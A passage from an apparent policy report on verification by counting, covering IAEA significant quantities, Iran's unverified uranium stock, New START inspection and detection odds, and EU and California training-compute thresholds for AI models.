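American agencies use lower numbers than the IAEA. The Energy Department's equivalent for plutonium is 4 kg, and Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its strictest security for 2 kg or more of plutonium, or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Commission's thresholds are less comparable to the IAEA's because they are meant to stop thieves, who might combine several hauls, while the IAEA checks on governments.

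The values are also uneven across materials. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium the same whether it comes from a weapons programme or spent fuel, although the mixture of isotopes affects how hard it is to use in a weapon. It exempts only plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238. Neptunium, which could also fuel a bomb, has no significant quantity. The IAEA's board judged in 1999 that it posed a much lower risk than uranium or plutonium and arranged for states to report it voluntarily. The IAEA may therefore be giving some materials too little attention and others more than they need.

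The IAEA did not defend 8 kg as the least a bomb needs. When Cochran and Paine published the first version of their paper in August 1994, IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The IAEA was then spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities, and Kyd thought that lower values could easily double the cost. In its official reply to Cochran and Paine, the agency said that it had repeatedly reviewed the values, considering the mass and isotopes needed, the technology available and the cost of inspections, and had each time found too little reason to change them.

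Moore makes the same argument more simply, saying that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often when the IAEA is already short of money. This is probably too simple, because the monthly, quarterly and yearly goals depend on conversion time, and a smaller significant quantity does not automatically shorten them. In the store with 100 containers, inspectors would have to check 69 instead of 44, an increase of 57%. At the large reprocessing plant, a lower value would change very little, because the smallest loss detectable from the accounts would still be about 264 kg, counted as 66 significant quantities instead of 33.

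The change would matter most at smaller plants. Cochran and Paine described one that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which 15 kg gets stuck in the equipment. The operator can measure the stuck plutonium to within 10%. After five years it amounts to 75 kg, and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to one significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years earlier.

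Representatives of the nuclear industry objected. An official at the American subsidiary of a British reprocessing company told the New York Times that the proposal would "drive the economics haywire", and suspected that its real aim was to close reprocessing plants. Other experts took positions in between. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, wanted a value of 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos from 1950 to 1970, doubted that terrorist groups could build a bomb with so little material and thought that announcing a lower standard would be a mistake.

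If people read the significant quantity as an estimate of how much material a bomb requires, the case for lowering it is strong. It is easier to defend as a way to allocate a fixed number of inspections, but then the figure depends as much on the inspection budget as on weapon physics. The advisory group called it a provisional guideline, which was more accurate than the way people have used it since.

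### The 20% line

The more pressing dispute is now over the jump in the rules at 20% enrichment, the line between low and highly enriched uranium. At 19.9%, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 377 kg of material. At 20%, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 125 kg of material. The timeliness goal for unirradiated material also drops from a year to a month. The uranium itself undergoes no comparable change at 20%. Cochran calculated that further enrichment could turn one significant quantity of uranium just under 20% into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which would count as three significant quantities.

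This mattered less when almost all civilian reactors used fuel enriched to below 5%. Many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 10% and 20%. Fuel below 5% cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, but HALEU may be able to, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of a June 2024 *Science* article by five scientists. The scientists suggested limiting reactor fuel enrichment to 10–12%.

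The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, objected that making a weapon from HALEU would be very complex and, for some types of fuel, impossible. It also said it would be ill-considered for the United States to redefine the category alone. Jill Hruby, administrator of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, said both sides had recommended an official assessment (NNSA, 2025). In January 2025 she was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies. She considered the type of reactor and the form and quantity of the fuel important, as well as its enrichment (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, 2025).

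Lyman (2025), one of the five scientists, later argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should get protection similar to that for bomb-usable amounts of highly enriched uranium. In fuel enriched to 19.75%, this is about 100 kg of uranium, while the IAEA's significant quantity for the same fuel is 380 kg. The proposal concerns security against theft, so it would not change the IAEA's value directly. But if 100 kg of this fuel is enough for a bomb, an inspection goal of 380 kg and a deadline of a year are hard to justify. Lyman cites national laboratory reports that describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible, which is close to the IAEA's own test of whether the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded".

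A single line is, however, easy for inspectors to check. They can measure enrichment with a radiation detector, and two laboratories testing the same sample should agree on whether it is above or below 20%. The CFE Treaty has a similar jump at 16.5 tonnes, its minimum weight for a tank. A second line at 10% or 12%, with its own significant quantity, would be just as easy to check and would make the jump smaller.

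### Iran's uranium and a count without inspectors

Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium shows how people use the unit. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. News reports commonly describe the stock as enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

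That is a reasonable shorthand, but the count depends on the value chosen for a significant quantity. With Cochran and Paine's value of 3 kg, the same uranium would make 88 significant quantities. The number of weapons Iran could build would also depend on its designs, its equipment and how much material it lost, so neither count is a forecast of that number.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed facilities since. Some nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the IAEA was still giving the figure of 440.9 kg, with its date, because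 it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

The IAEA also cannot account for an entire plant. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

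When the IAEA's board met on 19 November, more than 17 months had passed since the estimate. The goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month, and the IAEA puts the conversion time for compounds of this uranium at one to three weeks. That time assumes a state has everything else for a bomb ready. This may not be true of Iran, but the inspectors cannot tell without access.

The IAEA cannot calculate the MUF because it has an old book figure but no closing stock to compare with it. When inspectors return, measurement error will be only one possible reason for a difference from 440.9 kg. Some of the uranium may be buried under rubble, some may have leaked out during the bombing, and Iran may have moved some of it or enriched it further. One significant quantity at 60% enrichment is about 42 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the stock, so inspectors would have to account for more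 than 90% of the stock before they could rule out a loss of that size.

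## Checking declared numbers under START and New START

The warhead totals that each country declared under New START were hard to check, because the other side could open at most ten of that country's several hundred missiles a year. The parties therefore broke the totals down into statements about individual bases and missiles. Each side could compare the other's statements with satellite photographs, earlier messages or the missile itself.

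### From the database to the missile

Each country supplied its first full set of data within 45 days of New START taking effect, and then updated it every six months. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each update had to give the total number of warheads and the numbers on ICBMs, on SLBMs, and at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. Most of the data was confidential. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that either side could publish the three totals that the treaty limited, but that the coordinates, site diagrams and missile serial numbers stayed secret unless both agreed to release them.

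Under New START, the owner put a serial number, called a unique identifier, on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber and could not change it afterwards. If a missile travelled in a sealed canister, the number appeared on the canister as well as on the first stage, so inspectors could read it without opening the canister. START had recorded such numbers only for mobile ICBMs. If an inspector found a missile whose number was missing from the base's list, either the missile had been moved without a report or it had never been declared.

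Notifications kept the database current between updates. A country had to report when a missile moved to another site or changed from deployed to non-deployed, and give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. A missile in transit had to reach its destination within 30 days. If an American satellite photographed a new missile leaving a Russian plant without prior notice, the United States had grounds for a complaint. A Senate committee quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected that the United States would eventually learn the deployment and maintenance routine of each Russian missile and bomber.

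Each country also exhibited its types of weapon so that inspectors could recognise them later. Inspectors measured a missile's length and diameter at least twice, averaged the results and accepted a difference of up to 3% from the declared figure. A missile declared as 18 metres long could measure between 17.46 and 18.54 metres.

START's monitoring went further than New START's. Inspectors permanently watched the gates of missile assembly plants, and neither side could encrypt the telemetry from its test flights. Under New START the parties exchanged telemetry on no more than five launches a year, and in practice on one. START also allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, compared with New START's 18, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that ten of the 18 combined two of the old kinds, so New START also allowed 28 by the old count (10 × 2 + 8).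 The United States could accept lighter monitoring partly because it had 15 years of START records. It had counted Russia's mobile missiles as they entered and left the force, so it could check the first New START declarations against those counts.

### One inspection of a missile base

The ten combined visits, called Type One inspections, were to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were to places such as storage sites and repair plants. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out a Type One inspection almost minute by minute.

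The inspection team flew to an agreed airport and had up to four hours after landing to name the base it wanted to see. Within another hour, the hosts could no longer take missiles or large closed containers off the site, open closed silo doors, or start work on adding or removing re-entry vehicles.

At the base, the hosts declared the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile. If it was in a silo, they first checked that they were at the right one, using the hosts' satellite navigation receiver, which they had tested at two known points after landing and sealed in a case. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of arc of the silo's declared latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres in the north–south direction.

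The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away, and kept the rim of the silo in sight. The hosts could then lift off the missile's front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, and drive it to a building. The inspectors looked inside the transport vehicle before the hosts used it, followed it to the building, and checked that no other re-entry vehicles were there. They could also look down into the silo for up to three minutes each to see that the hosts had removed the whole front section.

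The hosts prepared the front section out of sight while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. The hosts could cover each re-entry vehicle to hide its design. The inspectors had the right to see the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones, which made it harder to hide two re-entry vehicles under one cover. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the inspectors checked the room again, in case the hosts had removed a re-entry vehicle and left it there.

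A front section can also hold other objects, such as decoys. If the hosts declared one of these non-nuclear, they had to demonstrate it, and they could do so with a neutron detector. They took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them to get B. If they had moved the object away from the missile, it passed when the average of two readings beside it was no higher than B + 4√B. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. If the counts varied only by chance, a harmless object would fail about once in 30,000 tests.

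The team leader recorded the results in an inspection report. If the inspectors had a question about an object or a building, they could ask for a photograph, which the hosts took with their own camera. Both sides signed the print. If the silo's coordinates did not match, the inspectors noted the discrepancy and carried on. The two governments had to decide whether a discrepancy was a violation.

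### What a wrong number proves

If the hosts declare four re-entry vehicles on a missile under New START and the inspectors count five, that count alone proves the declaration false. START inspections could not have exposed such an error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they only checked that a missile did not exceed the number attributed to its type. A Trident II, attributed eight warheads, would have passed with four, five or eight.

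Finding five re-entry vehicles on a missile declared to carry four would show that the declaration was false, but not that the country had exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia declared 1,474 warheads on 1 March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, so it would have needed 77 undeclared ones to exceed the limit. But a country caught making one false declaration could expect the other to doubt the rest.

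New START did not count stored re-entry vehicles, even those in a bunker at the same base as the missiles. START I did not restrict them either, according to the American legal analysis of that treaty. A government that secretly mounted stored warheads on its missiles would therefore have saved only the time needed to load them later, and it would have risked exposure.

### The odds of finding a false declaration

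Suppose a country has 150 missiles and has misdeclared 15 of them. An inspection of one missile chosen at random has a 15 ÷ 150 = 10% chance of finding a false declaration. If inspectors make ten such independent choices in a year, the chance that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that they find at least one false declaration is therefore about 65%.

| Missiles misdeclared, out of 150 | One inspection | Ten inspections (one year) | Twenty inspections (two years) |
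|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 29% | 49% |
| 15 | 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 60 | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The odds of detection depend on how many missiles have false declarations, not on how many extra warheads each one carries. A country that hid 60 warheads by adding one to each of 60 missiles would almost certainly be caught within a year. If it added four to each of 15 missiles, it would have about a one-in-three chance of escaping detection. Random inspection therefore works worst against missiles with room for many extra warheads, such as a Trident II, which can hold eight and normally carries four.

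The calculation also assumes that every misdeclared missile is available for inspection. The hosts declared loads only for missiles present at the base, so inspectors could not choose one on a submarine at sea. Visits to bomber bases also used some of the ten inspections. If only three inspections went to missile bases, the chance of finding at least one of the 15 false declarations would fall from 65% to 27%. The calculation further assumes that the hosts cannot predict which missile inspectors will choose or correct its load before the freeze begins.

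The Congressional Research Service expected random, short-notice inspections to deter both sides from concealing extra warheads. Even 60 hidden warheads would have been less than 4% of the limit, and a country that could legally keep them in storage had little reason to accept a 65% chance of being caught each year. The same odds would have done much less to deter a government that no longer cared whether the treaty survived.

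### The record

In 2011 the United States and Russia each carried out all 18 inspections they were allowed, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* lists 294 inspections and 17,516 notifications from February 2011 to early 2019. The two countries were allowed a combined 36 inspections a year, so 294 is about eight years' full allowance. The notifications averaged about six a day.

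Russia first missed a data update in March 2023. Before then, each country had been due to provide 23 updates after the initial exchange.

### Converted bombers and submarine tubes

A country could lower its count by converting or eliminating a weapon. This was expensive under START, because a country that wanted to take a submarine's launch tubes out of the count had to remove the entire missile section, which essentially meant destroying the submarine. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. Under START, these submarines therefore still counted as carrying 768 warheads (4 submarines × 24 tubes × 8 warheads per tube), though they no longer carried ballistic missiles.

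New START's conversion rules were much less demanding than START's. A country could convert a launch tube by removing its hatch, the structure around the hatch and, if it had one, the gas generator that pushes the missile out. For a bomber, it could modify the weapons bays and attachment points, modify the launchers that hold the weapons, or devise another method. The country might have to demonstrate the result, but the other country had no right to reject the method.

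The United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, or 56 in all, and converted some of its B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained that it could not verify that these changes were irreversible, and sent what the Federation of American Scientists called an unprecedented letter to the US Congress. The United States replied that it had followed rules Russia had agreed to.

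The dispute affected the count, because a country that declared exactly 800 launchers would be at 856 if 56 conversions turned out to be invalid. The American position was sound on one point, since the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. But it did require a converted tube to be "incapable of launching" a missile, and it did not specify how much work restoring the tube had to take. The US Senate had the same worry about Russia. When it approved the treaty, it required an annual report on any Russian conversion procedure that remained ambiguous.

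The two countries took the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission dealt well with technical questions, such as what equipment inspectors could use. Some critics thought the treaty's definition of a mobile launcher, which referred to a self-propelled vehicle, left out missiles on railway cars, since a locomotive pulls the car. The Congressional Research Service concluded that other provisions covered these missiles, and that the commission could amend the definition if Russia ever built such a launcher.

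But the commission could act only by agreement, and a country did not have to delay deploying a disputed new weapon during the talks. Likewise, the United States could keep leaving the converted tubes out of its total while Russia objected. The two countries were still discussing the matter in 2019.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors from its bases in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). The United States declared Russia in non-compliance in January 2023. On 28 February Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and the same day it stopped sending data and notifications.

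The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June, and it stopped hosting inspections. It continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the State Department (2023).

Russia still promised to keep to the limits. For 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. It therefore could not certify compliance, though it did not find that this threatened American security. Ordinary maintenance can change the count by that much. When a submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, returns from a long overhaul, the total rises by 64. Under the treaty, Russia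 would have had to report the change. The State Department conceded that even full data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months during talks. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", as translated in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He apparently meant the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles.

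In September, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). On 16 November, the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty was possible with all the nuclear states taking part, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

### What outsiders can still count

Satellites can still photograph silos, submarines in port, bombers and the bases of mobile missiles. Private analysts can do much of the same work with commercial images. But New START's bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and on concealment that impedes verification have lapsed.

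Anyone estimating a warhead total now has to assume a load for each missile. For the 240 American Trident IIs, the total is 960 at four warheads each and 1,920 at eight. If the United States restored its 56 converted tubes and filled them, the higher figure would rise by 448.

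## Counting the computation used to train a model

The computation used to train an AI model, like the number of warheads on a missile, cannot be seen from outside. The European Union and California nonetheless base legal duties on this computation, and they leave the developer to count it.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so it needs to estimate the training computation before the main training run starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how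 to count this computation and give 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose fines.

The presumption resembles SALT II's type rule, except that an AI developer can try to rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safety measures are not enough to rebut it, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

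California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

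A US executive order of October 2023 had already used the figure of 10^26. It required developers to report to the federal government on models above that figure, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three weeks earlier, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP but no known model exceeded 10^26, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

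### Two ways to calculate the number

The Commission's guidelines describe a calculation from hardware and another from the design of the model. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reach on average. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

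The other formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a developer goes through the same text several times, its tokens count each time.

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training one with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the figure above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

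The Thomson models, which Thomson Reuters released in 2026, show how much the estimate depends on its inputs. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that the company never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips and that the final training run for the larger model took three weeks. If all 368 ran for 21 days, N × L is 368 × 1,814,400 = 6.7 × 10^8 chip-seconds. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format. The run would have used about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's 50% utilisation, or 4.5 × 10^23 at 30%.

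Thomson Reuters modified Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Suppose its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. With 17 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. With 397 billion, it gives 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the threshold. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the chips performed, but the guidelines offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

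*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the same two methods. Its abstract mentions that compute is difficult to estimate for complex designs and that standard methods are needed.

The Commission lets developers use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have met the accuracy requirement. This margin is tolerable for a threshold that triggers an assessment, but it would be a bigger problem in a treaty between rivals. If the treaty set a limit of 10^25 FLOP, any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 up to the limit would leave it unclear whether the developer had exceeded the limit.

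### What counts as training

The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines also list particular cases, and say that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Activity | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | Count |
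| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data later discarded | Count |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reused | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out |
| Evaluations and simulated attacks to find weaknesses | Leave out |
| Research that helped only through what people learned from it | Leave out |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learned | Leave out |
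| Training a separate model that scores the new model's attempts | Leave out |

SB 53 is much shorter. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments.

The Commission's annex on counting does not name reinforcement learning, but its rule for synthetic data implies that the developer should count every attempt the model makes at a task, including discarded ones. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on a quarter of them. Producing the attempts takes about 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that counted only the training would report less than half of the total.

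The exemption for public synthetic data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the web can't tell how much computation went into each page. But it could also leave most of the computation uncounted. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a public collection of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text and small models trained on it. Generating all the text with a 12-billion-parameter model, like the one that wrote the collection's questions, would have taken about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the 600-million-parameter model took about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a third as much. A large developer could exempt its synthetic data by publishing it, though its competitors could then use the data too.

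The same project included instructions and reasoning examples in the data from the start, replacing the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning with a single stage. A law that counted only pretraining would have to define which part of such a run counts as pretraining. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting the stages together.

The EU count usually excludes failed runs. Suppose a developer abandons three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and then succeeds with one of 6 × 10^24. It has used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but would report 6 × 10^24, unless the successful run reused parameters from an earlier one. Excluding the failed runs makes sense if the count is meant to measure the finished model. But an inspector who estimated computation from how long the developer's chips had been running would get three times the declared figure, and would need the records of the failed runs to explain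 the difference.

### Modified models and number formats

If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the Commission treats it as the same model, and the additional compute counts toward its total. If another company modifies the model, it takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. With the assumptions above, Qwen3.5-397B took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson's final run used 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

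The answer could change if Thomson Reuters neither knew how much compute was used to train the original model nor could estimate it. The guidelines then use a third of a legal threshold instead. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the cutoff is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters's modification used far less. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the cutoff is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the modification used more than 20 times that. Whether a modification makes a company a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer has told it.

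The one-third rule also allows a model to cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone taking on the systemic-risk duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company modifies it using another 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original amount. The Commission could still act, because it calls the one-third criterion only indicative and can designate models itself.

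How to count operations in different number formats is also a matter of convention. AI chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a B200 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally. At the same utilisation, the Thomson run would count as 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit, with the same chips running for the same three weeks. A developer close to a threshold therefore has a reason to choose the slower format.

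The difference in speed between lower-precision and higher-precision arithmetic is growing. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, according to a LessWrong comment by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information (in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN 2026). A treaty could convert every operation to a common precision, but the parties would have to agree on the conversion rate.

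### Techniques that save computation

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways to make a model more capable without raising its counted compute. The US executive order, then still in force, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because at about that level it raised performance by a statistically significant 2% or so.

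SB 53 is stricter than the 15% rule. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 10% of that for fine-tuning, a total of 1.045 × 10^26. SB 53 covers the model because the total exceeds 10^26, but the 15% rule would have excluded the fine-tuning and left the model below that threshold.

A developer can also save computation through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, and they want regulators to take this saving into account. The Commission's guidelines, however, leave out the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 8 × 10^24 to generate outputs from it and train a smaller model on them.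 Only the 8 × 10^24 counts toward the smaller model. If the company never puts the larger model on the market, the presumption might not apply to either model.

Developers can also enlarge a small trained model and continue training it. The two researchers estimate that this saves 20–76% of the computation needed to train the larger model from scratch, and they again recommend adding the saving to the count. That would be a form of attribution, since the count would exceed the operations performed. Whether many runs crossed a threshold would depend on the saving assumed. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 6.3 × 10^25 if the technique saved 20%, which is below California's threshold, and as 2.1 × 10^26 if it saved 76%, which is above it.

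Computation spent on answering questions is harder to include, because it depends on how people use the model after release. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26, for users willing to pay. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents' measured capability changes when evaluators let them use more computation. Neither the EU nor California counts the computation spent on answers, and a developer could not declare it in advance.

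In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles for drafting such rules. The principles aim to reduce opportunities for gaming, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and let different companies and countries apply the rules consistently.

The EU guidelines do best on the second aim. Because evaluations and simulated attacks do not count, a company can test a model as much as it likes without getting closer to the threshold. The guidelines do worse on gaming, mainly because of how they treat parent models. On consistency, two companies with identical runs could report different numbers and both comply, because of the choice of method and the 30% margin. Tightening the rules to serve one aim can make them worse on another. For example, if parent models counted in full, the count for every small model distilled from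 a big one would include the big one's total, even if the small model was much less capable.

### Frontier models below the threshold

The case for counting computation depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation perform better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued on this basis that training compute was the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. The pattern holds best among models trained with similar methods at about the same time.

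In December 2026 Anthropic showed that the computation used to train a model can be a poor guide to its capability. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

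Outsiders had expected the numbers to grow. In a March 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

California does not treat a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, so Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold. Nesov, who is guessing from outside the company, thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above it, and has suggested 3 × 10^26 for an early version of Fable. The EU threshold of 10^25 is more likely to cover the other models, though they may be below that too.

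In the forum discussion of international agreements, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposals that rely on verifying computation, because a country might reach dangerous capabilities with clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's argument holds for a single improvement in methods, but methods have kept improving.

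### What a fixed threshold means after three years

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b.

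Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averages 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the computation a developer needs to reach the same capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to a sixth of the previous year's amount.

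The estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from 1 to 50. The first two Llama generations imply factors of 5 and 4, while the third implies 20. The researchers trusted the third result less but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed, but could not test, that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three other estimates, which come to about 3 or 4 a year.

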